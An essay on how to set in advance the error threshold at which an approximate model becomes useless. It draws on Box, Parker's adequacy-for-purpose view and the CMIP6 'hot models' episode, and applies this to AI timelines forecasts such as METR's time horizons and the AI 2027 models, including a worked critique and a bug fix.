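# How to decide in advance when an approximate model of AI development has become useless

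## The question and the models it is asked of

In a 1987 textbook, the British statistician George Box and his co-author Norman Draper wrote that all models are wrong, and that the practical question is "how wrong do they have to be to not be useful". The same question applies to models of AI development. Such a model is a set of explicit assumptions, usually with equations, that yields statements about how fast AI will progress or when it will reach some milestone. Every such model simplifies, so finding an error in one is not enough to show that people should stop using it. Showing that requires a usefulness threshold, which is the amount of error beyond which people should no longer rely on the model for a stated purpose.

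### Box's remark

In "Science and Statistics" (1976), George Box wrote twice on one page that all models are wrong. Because adding detail will not make a model correct, he argued, scientists should look for an economical description. They should also watch for what is "importantly wrong". He gave the example that nature contains no normal distribution and no straight line, yet calculations that assume both often match real results closely enough. Rick Wicklin quotes the paper at length in SAS's *Did George Box say, "All models are wrong, but some are useful"?*

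The familiar line "All models are wrong but some are useful" is a section heading in Box's *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building* (1979), the text of a talk from April 1978. The section discusses the gas law PV = RT, which relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of a gas through a constant R. No real gas obeys the law exactly, but it is often a good approximation, and Box added that its form is informative because it comes from a physical picture of how gas molecules behave. He thought there was no need to ask whether such a model is true, only whether it is "illuminating and useful".

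The answer for the gas law depends on the conditions in which it is used. Carbon dioxide at room temperature and ordinary pressure departs from the law by about half a percent. When it is compressed until it is about to turn liquid, it fills less than half the volume that the law gives. An engineer can look up these errors in a chart beforehand and decide where to stop using the law, but nobody has such a chart for a model of AI development.

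The 1987 book contains both forms of the remark. On page 424, Box and Draper defend using a polynomial, a simple curve, in place of an unknown true relation, and repeat that some wrong models are useful. The "how wrong" sentence is on page 74, according to Today in Science History's *George E.P. Box Quotes*. Several websites place it on page 424, but Wicklin looked there and did not find it. The popular form is reassuring to modellers. Answering the "how wrong" question requires a quantity, which neither sentence gives. The Strategy Bridge's *Right, Wrong, & Relevant* objects that usefulness alone is "a criterion with no definition", so the saying excuses a model's faults before anyone has examined them. That seems a fair complaint about how people use the saying, and the remedy is to define "useful" case by case.

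### False, inaccurate, misleading, useless

Arguments about AI forecasts often mix four complaints. A model is *false* when at least one of its assumptions is untrue. Every model is false in this sense, and that alone settles very little. Amstat News (2015) gives the example of the system that keeps a spacecraft from tumbling. Engineers design it with Newton's mechanics, though relativity and quantum theory have shown that mechanics to be wrong, because its answers are close enough and the newer physics would make the calculation intractable.

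A model is *inaccurate* when its outputs lie far from what happens. A false assumption need not make a model inaccurate, and Box gave a formula for the connection. Suppose an assumption is off by an amount β − β₀. The error that reaches the answer is roughly

(β − β₀) × φ,

where φ is the rate at which the answer changes as the assumption changes. A big mistake does little harm where φ is small, and a slight one can ruin the answer where φ is large. Bartlett's test, a standard way to compare the spread of several groups of data, goes badly astray if the data have heavier tails than the normal curve. The usual test for comparing averages hardly changes under the same fault.

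A *misleading* model leads its users to a wrong conclusion with no sign of the error. Box thought this was the dangerous case. Statisticians normally check a model by looking at the gaps between its predictions and the data. But fitting picks the parameters that make those gaps look as much as possible like harmless noise, even when the model is wrong. An accurate model can also mislead if people mistake its output for something else.

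A model is *useless* when it does not help with the task at hand. Inaccuracy is one of several possible causes. The prediction that AI will improve somewhat next year is very likely correct, but it does not help anyone make a decision. An elaborate model adds nothing if it predicts no better than assuming that the past trend will continue. And a model whose dates are off by two years may be good enough for someone who only needs to know the decade.

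### Three kinds of AI model

A forecast is a statement about what will happen by some date, preferably with a probability, to which a person or group commits. A model's output is not a forecast until someone commits to it. A scenario describes one concrete course of events in detail, and its writers do not expect all of it to come true. AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others released in April 2025, is a scenario of rapid AI progress. The timelines model behind it gave December 2028 for a "superhuman coder". Lifland's own median was 2030, because he allowed for unidentified mistakes in the model. In a 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, he judges that 2030 now looks more accurate. The model's output and Lifland's forecast should therefore be assessed separately.

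"Model" is also the common word for a system such as ChatGPT. To avoid confusion, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) uses "model" only for statistical models and calls the systems "AIs".

**Extrapolating a measured trend.** METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures AIs by their *time horizon*: the length of task, in human expert working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, timed skilled professionals on most of them, and had each AI attempt every task about eight times. For each AI they then fitted the curve

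p = σ(β(log h − log t)).

Here t is the time successful people took, p is the AI's chance of success, σ is the S-shaped logistic function that turns any number into a probability, β sets how steeply p falls as t grows, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero, so p is σ(0), which is one half.

The extrapolation uses the h and release date of each leading AI to estimate a doubling time. Extending the line also gives dates for future values of h. Kwa and colleagues found that h rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and doubled about every 207 days. A working month is 167 hours, about 6.5 doublings beyond o3, so at that rate h would reach it in 3.7 years, at the end of 2028. The paper's central estimate is mid-2029, because o3 was above the trend line. Box's formula applies here. If every measured horizon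 were ten times too long, the date would be 3.3 doublings later, or a little under two years. If the doubling time were four months instead of seven, the date would be about a year and a half earlier. An error of less than a factor of two in the doubling time therefore moves the date nearly as far as a tenfold error in the measurements.

A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, but it is easily misread as how long an AI can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AIs usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The horizon also doesn't cover all two-hour work, since most of the tasks are tidy software problems that a computer can score. Horizons at 80% success are four to six times shorter than those at 50%. Nguyen and Fithian add that a time horizon is a statistical estimate, not a direct measurement.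 In their reanalysis, tasks hardly get harder for AIs between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. The METR chart therefore relies on two models, the curve used to estimate each point and the line through the points, and either can fail without the other.

The points have also become less certain. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Its November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One of these tasks was to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged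 none of the AIs' designs useful.

**Estimating from computing power.** Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, drafted in 2020 for the funder Open Philanthropy, starts from computation rather than test results. Its main input is a set of guesses at how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, one with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. The guesses are based on biological quantities, ranging from the computation a human brain performs while growing up to the computation performed by all nervous systems in evolutionary history. The other inputs are the falling price of computation, improvements in algorithms and how much the biggest project would be willing to spend. Cotra weighted the guesses and calculated the probability, for each year, that somebody could afford the training run. Her median was around 2050, and two years later she moved it to about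 2040.

**Simulating AI that speeds up AI research.** The AI Futures Project builds its models around a feedback loop in which AI helps to write code, which speeds up research, which yields better AI. The main inputs to the April 2025 model were METR's trend, a guess at the time horizon that a superhuman coder would need, and a guess at how much AI would accelerate research before then. Running the simulation many times gave a spread of dates. Critics soon found flaws in the model's equations. Its successor, the AI Futures Model, came out around the end of 2025 and forecasts a slightly weaker milestone, the Automated Coder. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this milestone as the point at which an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The inputs include trends in computing power and human research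 labour, and an anchor that sets how capable an Automated Coder must be. That anchor can be the time horizon, the revenue of the leading AI company, or *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The model outputs dates for the Automated Coder and for later milestones, such as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The AI Futures Project also offers a version that anyone can work by hand. It assumes that u − 1 grows exponentially, where u is the coding uplift. In 2026, Kokotajlo's median inputs were a current uplift of 2, a doubling of u − 1 every five months, and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder. With these inputs, u − 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The wait becomes 44 months if the current uplift is 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as something like a lower bound, and 13 months if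 it is 4, the average from a survey of Anthropic's staff.

The equations are the same in all three cases, so anyone judging this model has to say whether they are judging the equations or the inputs. For example, early in 2026 Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. The reasons the AI Futures Project lists include two changed inputs. He cut his estimate of the time horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one.

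### Why the limit should come before the results

Box dealt with error by fitting a tentative model, examining critically where it departed from the data, repairing it and fitting it again. This works well where data arrive steadily, but a model whose main output is a single date can be checked against only one outcome, which comes late. Suppose the date is mid-2028 and the Automated Coder arrives in early 2030. A defender can call twenty months a near miss for such an uncertain forecast. A critic can answer that a company that hired and borrowed because it expected 2028 has since gone bankrupt. Neither contradicts their earlier statements, because neither said in advance how large a miss would count.

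In November 2026, before the main dates in the AI 2027 forecast had fallen due, two writers reached opposite verdicts on it. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, called the forecast and the METR chart "badly misleading" and much too fast. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that improves AI), read a METR study of Anthropic as putting the world "several months ahead of the AI 2027 timeline". Earlier that year, the AI Futures Project had itself estimated that reality was moving at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's speed. Naam judged by the length of real tasks that AIs complete inside OpenAI and Google, and Zvi by how much AI accelerates research at Anthropic. Both measures are reasonable, but nobody had settled beforehand which would decide the matter, so each writer could pick one and reach a verdict.

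The conditions on a forecast can also change after it is published. In 2026 the AI Futures Project announced that its forecasts would from then on be conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. The group admitted that it had been unclear about this, and that its published materials had implied one reading while some members assumed the other. When a government slows AI development and the milestone comes late, the forecast has failed if it was unconditional, but remains untested if it was conditional on that speed.

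### The parts of a threshold

A threshold that could have prevented these disputes has seven parts. In the table's invented example, an agency that tests new AIs has to build its test tasks a year ahead, and somebody offers it a model in which the growth of the time horizon speeds up.

| Part | What it settles | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | who uses the model, and for what | the agency, to decide how long next year's test tasks must be |
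| Measure | the quantity that people will compare with the prediction | METR's 50% time horizon for the best public AI, or a named substitute if METR calls the value unreliable |
| Baseline | the simple forecast that the model must beat | the horizon goes on doubling every seven months |
| Tolerance | the error that the user can bear in one prediction | a factor of two either way, because the agency builds some spare tasks |
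| Pass mark | the results that count as failure | two of four quarterly predictions outside the tolerance, or a larger average error than the baseline's |
| Date | when the judging takes place | 31 December 2027, on the values that METR has published by then |
| Consequence | what the user does if the model fails | the agency drops it and plans by the baseline |

The tolerance and the pass mark are easy to confuse. The tolerance depends on the agency's circumstances, here its stock of spare tasks. The pass mark also has to allow for luck, since chance will sometimes make a good model miss or a bad one hit. The agency has to decide what it wants the model for before it sets either. If it wanted to know only whether AIs will be able to do month-long tasks this decade, it could tolerate an error much larger than a factor of two, and the same model with the same record might pass.

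## Saying what the model is for

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* that nobody can verify a model of a natural system, even though people would like that assurance before relying on one. They had in mind computer models of groundwater and rock chemistry, such as those used to judge whether a proposed nuclear waste store in Nevada would be safe.

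To verify a statement is to establish that it is true. Oreskes and colleagues argue that this is possible only in a closed system, such as a mathematical proof, where nothing from outside can affect the result. Suppose a writer says she will stay at home and work on a paper if it rains tomorrow. It rains, but a friend calls and finds no one home. The friend concludes that the statement was false, then learns that the writer's mother has died. The statement didn't account for that possibility, and a model of an aquifer always leaves out some possibilities too.

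A successful prediction does not show that a model is correct either. If the friend finds the writer at home, that does not mean it is raining, because the writer may have decided to work through a fine day. Likewise, when a model's output matches the data, a quite different model might have matched them too, or two of the model's errors may have cancelled out. Groundwater modellers often tuned a model to half of their data and "verified" it on the other half. According to Oreskes and colleagues, the model usually fitted the second half badly and the modellers tuned it again. Oreskes and colleagues also cite a review of five studies that compared groundwater models' predictions with what later happened, in which none of the models had predicted accurately.

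They conclude that data can confirm a model only in part and by degrees. Wendy Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, thinks that even partial confirmation is usually the wrong thing to look for. Modellers already know that their model is false, and once people hear that data have "confirmed" it, they may trust outputs that nobody has checked. She recommends instead testing the hypothesis that the model is adequate for a particular purpose.

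### Success once and success reliably

Parker defines adequacy in two ways. A model is adequate for a purpose in a single instance if using it in that instance achieves the purpose. It is adequate for a purpose in a type of use if people who use it that way are very likely to achieve the purpose.

Her example of the second definition is a model of storm surge, the rise in sea level near a hurricane. Its purpose is to predict whether the water at certain places on the US coast will pass preset danger levels within 48 hours. She also specifies the type of use, in which forecasters at the National Hurricane Center run the model by their normal procedure, with the power on and in a climate like today's. If the model is adequate, their predictions will nearly always be right. A single correct prediction, even a lucky one, would satisfy the first definition.

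This distinction causes trouble for forecasts of events that happen only once. If AI reaches some milestone in the month that a timelines model gave, the model was adequate in the first sense for everyone who planned by that month. People choosing a model today need one that is adequate in the second sense, but there is little evidence about which models are. Hurricane forecasters can build up a record because hurricanes come every year, whereas a timelines model's date for a milestone can be checked only once, however many people plan by it.

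### Five things that have to fit, and a minimum

Accuracy is only part of what makes a model adequate. According to Parker, a model must at once suit its target (the part of the world it represents), its user, the method by which the user applies it, the circumstances, and the goal. Very accurate equations can still explain nothing to a user who cannot find the explanation in them. A simplification that is harmless under one method can make the results useless under another, if it magnifies errors in the starting data that the other method supplies.

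In 2014 Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues evaluated a computer model for ranking water policies in the Rhine delta in the Netherlands up to the end of this century. The model had to be accurate enough about floods and droughts, fast enough for officials to compare many courses of action within a five-year programme, and transparent enough for them to explore the options with the people affected. A slower, more detailed model might have represented the river better but been less useful.

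The threshold for an adequate model depends on the user's goal. Some goals are all or nothing, such as finding the source of a pollutant in a river. Others can be achieved to different degrees, and for these Parker ranks the possible achievements from P<sub>min</sub>, the least that the user would accept, to P<sub>max</sub>, the most that the user wants. The higher the achievement a model reliably helps its users reach, the fitter it is for the purpose. A model that cannot reliably help them reach at least P<sub>min</sub> is inadequate.

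Someone therefore has to choose both the minimum and how likely "very likely" has to be. Parker gives no number for either, and says only that the second can depend on how important the purpose is. In the testing agency example, the minimum was the tolerance of a factor of two, and the pass mark was a rough check on the likelihood.

Ecologists faced the same problem earlier. In *Testing ecological models*, Rykiel (1996) wanted modellers to state a model's purpose, performance criteria and context before testing it. The most common fault he found was that modellers did not state their criteria. He wrote that a promise to validate a model "by comparison with empirical data" means little until the modeller specifies the standard of comparison. Rykiel kept the word "validated", which Oreskes and colleagues had attacked, but for him it means only that a model meets stated requirements in a stated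 context, so modellers have to test the model again if the context changes.

### How to test for adequacy

Sometimes we can reject a model just by looking at how it is built. Parker's example is a climate model that treats the ocean as a slab with no internal movement, so nobody can use it to learn how ocean circulation will change. The way a model is built tends to be weaker evidence in its favour. For example, if a species of mouse shares certain biochemical pathways with humans and is easy to keep in a laboratory, we have some reason to think it will be suitable for testing a drug.

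Evaluators can also test a model's individual components. For example, engineers may specify in advance that one component's output must stay within 5% of the observed values. But a large error in one component may not make the whole model bad if another component reliably offsets it.

The most convincing test of a model is to try it on a sample of its intended uses. For example, an evaluator can check whether a model predicts a wind farm's output to a given accuracy by comparing many of its predictions with the power produced. A success is stronger evidence when the sample is large and its cases are not unusually easy.

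Many purposes don't allow such a direct test. Engineers want to know whether their model of drifting radioactive material works before a reactor leaks. Climate scientists run their models on several scenarios of future emissions, and at most one of those will happen. In such cases, evaluators can only test the model indirectly, on something similar, such as the spread of another substance at another site. If that site is flat and the land around the reactor is hilly, good results there only weakly support using the model for the reactor.

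Haasnoot's team had to work this way because their predictions ran to 2100. They ran the model on past years and checked whether it correctly placed the water in a key set of lakes above or below the levels at which serious damage begins. They also changed the dikes in the model and asked whether experts found the resulting drop in flood damage plausible. After enough favourable answers, they declared the model adequate. Parker observes that they did not explain why those answers together were sufficient. Writing down a pass mark beforehand would have supplied that explanation.

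A timelines model for AI is in a similar position, since its one direct test comes too late for most users. They can test it indirectly every few months, for instance on METR's time horizons, but these tests are rather like the flat site. Predicting the next point on a fairly smooth trend is easier than predicting a period in which AI does most of the research, so success at the first is limited evidence that the model can do the second.

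### The climate models that ran too hot

In one well-documented case, climate scientists set models aside for one purpose and kept them for others. Research centres around the world pool their simulations in the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, whose sixth round is called CMIP6. *Climate simulations* (Hausfather, Marvel and colleagues, 2022) defines two measures of how strongly a model warms. The *equilibrium climate sensitivity* is the eventual warming after carbon dioxide doubles and stays doubled. The *transient climate response* is the warming reached by the time carbon dioxide doubles, if it rises by 1% a year.

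Many CMIP6 models had a high equilibrium sensitivity. Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022), a companion to the article by Hausfather and colleagues, puts 18% of them above 5°C and 27% above the hottest model of the previous round. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), a conference abstract that treats the episode as a case of adequacy for purpose, notes that these high-sensitivity models had sophisticated physics and did well on a range of performance measures. But evidence from temperature records, the distant past and studies of physical processes pointed to a sensitivity of about 2.6 to 4.1°C, and the hottest models reproduced past temperatures poorly.

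Until then, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had mostly given every model equal weight. It now adjusted the global temperature results to fit the other evidence, which lowered projected warming in 2100 by 0.2 to 0.7°C, depending on the scenario. Hausfather and colleagues found that other researchers could get nearly the same result by leaving out every model with a transient response outside 1.4 to 2.2°C, which removes about 40% of the models.

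They wanted researchers to keep the hot models for some purposes. Carbon Brief puts the chance that the true sensitivity exceeds 5°C at more than 5%, and hot models are useful for studying that risk. They are also useful for studying what the world is like at 2°C of warming. Researchers take each model's output from the year it reaches 2°C, so it doesn't matter that some models get there too soon. Hot models can also be used to study impacts that depend little on a model's sensitivity, such as drought in the American southwest.

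Later work supported using hot models to study regional impacts. Researchers compared models' results for heavy rain, drought and wildfire conditions in many regions, and in most cases found no link between those results and the models' climate sensitivity. The Met Office's *Impact studies should include high-sensitivity climate models* quotes their conclusion that hot models are "just as valid" for regional projections. *Regional impacts poorly constrained by climate sensitivity* (Swaminathan, Schewe and colleagues, 2024) recommends selecting models by how well they perform on the impact of interest.

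The screening may itself have been a mistake. *The world is on track to warm 25% more* (Aris, 2026) reports a study led by Gergana Gyuleva at ETH Zurich. Earlier studies had graded the models on the years 1981 to 2014, when natural variability held temperatures down. Her team corrected for this and added satellite measurements of the energy entering and leaving the atmosphere. Their best estimate of the transient response was 2.25°C, compared with the IPCC's 1.8°C. A model that matched her team's estimate would have fallen just outside the 1.4 to 2.2°C screen.

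Aris writes as if the result were settled, but Gyuleva told him that it needs more evidence from other sources, and other work from 2026 points against it. Boardman, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years*, used temperatures up to 2024 and estimated 1.81°C, with a 90% range of 1.28 to 2.33°C. Bimpiri, Hocking and Mauritsen (2026), in *Climate models with moderate climate sensitivity*, found that models of moderate sensitivity best reproduce the size of the planet's energy imbalance. The case for screening now looks weaker than it did in 2022, though it still has support. Planners who kept the hot models for worst cases will have less to redo if Gyuleva is right.

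### One AI model, three purposes

The version of the AI Futures Project's model that anyone can work by hand is simple enough to treat in the same way. With u for today's coding uplift, U for the uplift at the Automated Coder and D for the doubling time of u − 1, the wait for the Automated Coder is

D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1)).

Kokotajlo's inputs (u = 2, U = 20, D = 5 months) gave 21 months. Imagine three people who want to use this result.

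**Choosing a career.** A graduate can start a five-year doctorate or take a job now, and she prefers the job if the Automated Coder will probably arrive before she would finish. She only needs to know whether it will arrive before month 60. Even the lowest estimate of u, 1.04, gives a wait of only 44 months, so she would take the job under every estimate. If u is 2, D would have to exceed 14 months to change her choice. The model gives her the wrong answer only if the milestone comes after month 60, so its forecast could be more than three years too early without misleading her.

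A legislature wants rules on outside testing to be in force when the Automated Coder arrives. Passing them takes 18 months, and the drafters expect them to be out of date a year later. If they start now, the rules will be in force and up to date only from month 18 to month 30, so the model fails for this purpose if the milestone comes outside that window. With the other inputs unchanged, the model places the milestone inside the window only if u is between about 1.3 and 2.6. The values currently in use range from 1.04 to 4, so the legislators can reject the model for this purpose before any result is in, at least until somebody measures u better.

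**Finding the assumptions that matter most.** A research funder wants to know which input to pay people to measure. Moving u from 1.04 to 4 changes the wait by 31 months. For D to matter as much, its plausible values would have to span more than seven months, for example from 3 to a little over 10. If the funder thinks D is better known than that, the model supports paying to measure u. The model fails at this use if D, U or something left out turns out to be a bigger source of error than u. It already fails for a funder who wants to know how much the supply of chips matters, because computing power is not among the inputs and affects the wait only through D.

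Suppose the Automated Coder arrives in month 44 because u was 1.04, not 2 as Kokotajlo assumed. The forecast was off by 23 months. The legislature's rules are out of date, so the model failed for that purpose, but the graduate was right to take the job. The funder did best, because the input that the model singled out was the one that was wrong.

### Changing the purpose afterwards

A forecaster can also use these three verdicts to cheat, by announcing after a date has failed that the model was only ever meant to show which assumptions matter. Oreskes and colleagues raised this worry in a note on C. F. Tsang, who wrote about groundwater models. Tsang had advised that when uncertain data make a performance criterion impossible to meet, modellers should replace it with one that is more plausible and still acceptable. Oreskes and colleagues asked who decides what is plausible and acceptable.

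Parker's own advice can look like permission to switch to an easier purpose. The philosopher Joel Katzav doubts that anyone can establish whether climate models are adequate for predicting long-term change within stated margins. Parker replies that evaluators can, for example, consider whether the models are adequate for finding out what *could* happen.

That move seems fair if the modeller admits that the model has not been shown adequate for the first purpose and offers separate evidence for the second. The climate scientists met both conditions. They said in print that the hot models were unsuitable for estimating likely warming, and others then tested the regional uses separately. Rykiel likewise counts restricting a model to a narrower domain as a legitimate response to a failed test, along with recalibrating it, rebuilding it and declaring it invalid. He also accepts that the criteria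 for a research model may change as the model develops. Such changes are harmless while only the model's builders depend on it. But the purpose has to be public before other people act on the model, because a graduate who gave up a doctorate because of a date from the model gains nothing from hearing later that the date was an illustration.

### When the builder is not the user

Bokulich and Parker (2021), in *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose*, extended the view from models to data sets, which they would also judge by their fitness for particular purposes. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, uses a case from microbiome research to object that adequacy for purpose can stop being a good evaluation tool when one group generates the data and another uses them.

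METR's time horizon seems open to the same objection, since METR produces it and others use it. METR cannot test it for purposes it doesn't know about, and few investors or officials could repeat the curve-fitting. The number is good for comparing one AI with another, but an official who mistakes it for the time an AI can work alone will plan badly.

Parker partly answers Wallis's objection in her reply to the complaint that her view blames models for their users' mistakes. She says that a verdict of "inadequate" applies only to the use being assessed, and that the best remedy may be to change the method rather than the model. On this view a builder cannot certify a model for everyone, but it can publish which uses it has tested and how large the errors were, and warn against particular uses, as METR did for measurements above 16 hours. Each user then has to decide whether those tests resemble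 their intended use. Many users cannot judge that, so Wallis's objection still applies to them unless someone with the expertise, such as a regulator or an auditor, makes the comparison for them.

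## Judging a model by its construction before its predictions fall due

Reviewers can inspect a model long before any of its predictions fall due. They can ask what evidence supports each assumption, vary the inputs to see which ones drive the result, check that the code does what the write-up describes, and run the model backwards to compare it with past data. In 2025 outsiders did all of this to the timelines model behind AI 2027. The model's builders replied in detail, and the two sides still disagree about what the faults imply.

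### From fifteen minutes to a superhuman coder

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) predicts when a leading AI company will have a *superhuman coder*. With 5% of its computing power, the company could run 30 times as many copies of this AI as it has human research engineers, each doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best engineer. The simpler of the paper's two models extends METR's trend in time horizons at 80% success.

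The simulation starts from a horizon H₀ of 15 minutes, the value for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, and a doubling time T₀ of 4.5 months. It ends at the horizon a superhuman coder would need on METR's kind of task, which Jurkovic put at 1.5 months of working time (about 250 hours) and Lifland at 10 years (20,000 hours). These figures are medians, and the simulation draws most of its inputs at random from wide ranges.

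Lifland gave a 45% probability to exponential growth, H = H₀ × 2<sup>t/T₀</sup>, 10% to growth that slows down, and 45% to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The write-up describes the superexponential curve only in words. Its equation comes from *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which a computational physicist published in June 2025 under the name titotal.

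Let α be the fraction by which each doubling time shrinks, here 0.1. The doublings take T₀, then T₀(1 − α), then T₀(1 − α)², or 4.5 months, 4.05 months, 3.65 months and so on. The first n of them together take

t = T₀ × (1 − (1 − α)<sup>n</sup>) / α.

As n grows, (1 − α)<sup>n</sup> shrinks towards zero, so t never exceeds T₀/α, which is 45 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into that time because they keep getting shorter. Solving for n and putting the answer into H = H₀ × 2<sup>n</sup> gives the horizon at time t:

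H = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)<sup>−k</sup>, where k = ln 2 / (−ln(1 − α)) ≈ 6.6.

At 45 months the bracket is zero and H is infinite. Beyond that point the equation has no meaningful value, and when titotal entered the year 2030 the answer was a complex number. The simulation avoids this by stopping at the required horizon. The table shows how long each curve takes to reach that horizon with median inputs, before adjusting for AI speeding up research.

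| Start and end of the curve | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to 250 hours (Jurkovic) | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes to 20,000 hours (Lifland) | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds to 20,000 hours | 234 months | 45 months |

Next the model adds 4 months for making the AI cheap and fast enough. It treats the total as an amount of work, measured in months of progress at the 2024 pace, and lets the pace rise as AIs help with research. Let x be the fraction of the work already done, m₀ = 1.1 the factor by which AI speeds up research on algorithms at the start, and m₁ = 8.5 Lifland's median for the factor at the end. In between, the code used

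m = m₀ × (m₁/m₀)<sup>x</sup>.

In this model, half of AI progress comes from better algorithms and half from extra computing power, and AI speeds up only the algorithmic half. The overall pace is therefore (m + 1)/2. Integrating over x shows that the work takes about 52% as long as it would at a constant pace. The model then subtracts 1.2 months because companies have new AIs in-house before they release them.

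With Lifland's medians, the superexponential curve gives (37 + 4) × 0.52 − 1.2 ≈ 20 months, or December 2026. Changing only the curve, to an exponential, gives 39 months, or July 2028, which is more than a year and a half later. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports January 2027 and September 2028 for these two cases, so this hand calculation captures most of what the code did.

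### The evidence for the curve

titotal's main complaint was that hardly anything supported the superexponential curve. One argument in the write-up was that companies now release AIs sooner after finishing them. But if GPT-4 waited seven months for release and newer AIs wait one, then the companies finished these AIs further apart than the release dates suggest, and progress has been slower than it looks. The builders withdrew that argument. They had also pointed out that METR's doubling time was 3.5 months from 2024 onwards, against seven months over the whole period since 2019. titotal answered that a one-off gain, or a new and faster exponential, would look the same. The builders later agreed that the speedup was not strong evidence.

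That left the conceptual case, which the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* developed in December 2025. A time horizon compares AIs with people, so an AI that is better than the best human coders at tasks of every length would probably succeed more than 80% of the time however long the task. Its horizon would then be infinite, which steady doubling never reaches. If such an AI ever exists, horizon growth must at some point have become faster than exponential. METR's researchers had made the same argument.

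The builders also think that long tasks depend mainly on planning and noticing mistakes, and that these skills carry over from one long task to another. If so, going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks should take less new ability than going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks. titotal doubted that this holds for AIs, because they learn from examples and there are far more worked examples of short tasks than of long ones. The builders now say that 45% was too low.

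The argument from infinite horizons seems sound, but it doesn't establish when the speedup starts or how strong it is, and the date depends on both. The write-up gave no reason for setting α at 10%, and the original simulation used that figure with no uncertainty. The curve takes 51 months to reach Lifland's required horizon with α at 5%, and 22 months with α at 20%.

Lifland later estimated how hard various jumps in the horizon would be, without looking at what his answers implied for α. Comparing a jump from one hour to four with a jump from one week to four implied an α of about 7%. Comparing weeks with years implied about 30%, so no curve with a constant α can match both. In a 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, he said the method's two biggest limitations were the shape of the curve and how widely people disagree about the horizon a superhuman coder needs.

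The last row of the table comes from another of titotal's objections. Since T₀/α does not contain H₀, the curve reaches infinity on the same date whatever the starting horizon is. When a Reddit user cut the starting horizon in the simulation to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

The builders replied that nobody should change the starting horizon on its own. If doublings get quicker as AIs improve, a much weaker AI must have a much longer doubling time. Under the model's rule, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would need about 16 years for its next doubling. This is a fair answer to the nanosecond test, but it doesn't address the model's sensitivity to α. Lifland gave α a range of values in a May 2025 update.

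### A bug that running the model backwards exposed

titotal also ran the model into the past, which its builders had not done. For earlier years the speedup formula gave factors below 1, as though AI had once slowed research down. It implied that AI progress was now 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had guessed in the write-up that AI tools made progress in algorithms 3–30% faster.

The cause was a coding error. Lifland had meant the code to interpolate the gain from AI, m − 1, rather than m itself:

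m = 1 + (m₀ − 1) × ((m₁ − 1)/(m₀ − 1))<sup>x</sup>.

Halfway through the work, the intended formula gives a factor of 1.87, while the formula in the code gave 3.06. With the intended formula, the work takes 65% as long as it would at a constant pace, not 52%. For 60 months of work, roughly the model's median, that means 39 months instead of 31. In the full simulation, the correction moved the median date about nine months later.

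The same bug had worsened the model's fit to METR's past measurements. titotal found that the superexponential curve fitted them badly once the speedups were included, and the exponential one fitted only loosely. After the correction, the superexponential curve fits well and the exponential one fits the earliest points worse. The builders attributed the good fit largely to luck. They added that they would have found the bug if they had made this comparison before publishing.

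Lifland is wary of using past data as evidence for the curve. He told AXRP that his belief in an eventual speedup hardly depends on those data, so fitting the curve to them might be a bit like cheating. But running a model backwards is useful even to someone who shares that view, because it can expose mistakes that have nothing to do with how AI develops.

Even a good fit to past data would not have settled much about the future. titotal fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points, each with three adjustable numbers, and could see almost no difference between them over the period with data. The superexponential curve, with α at 8.4%, reaches infinity by 2030, while the other gives a horizon of a few months in that year. titotal then drew six curves and gave a plausible argument for each, which in some cases meant ignoring part of the data. Five reached Lifland's ten-year horizon, at dates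 from mid-2026 to 2035, and one never did. The model's builders liked this part of the critique and said it would have suited their own blog.

### The second model and the published graph

Lifland put more weight on the other model, benchmarks-and-gaps. It starts from the date when AIs match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR. It then adds the time needed to reach a longer horizon and to close several other gaps, such as handling large codebases and working without automatic feedback.

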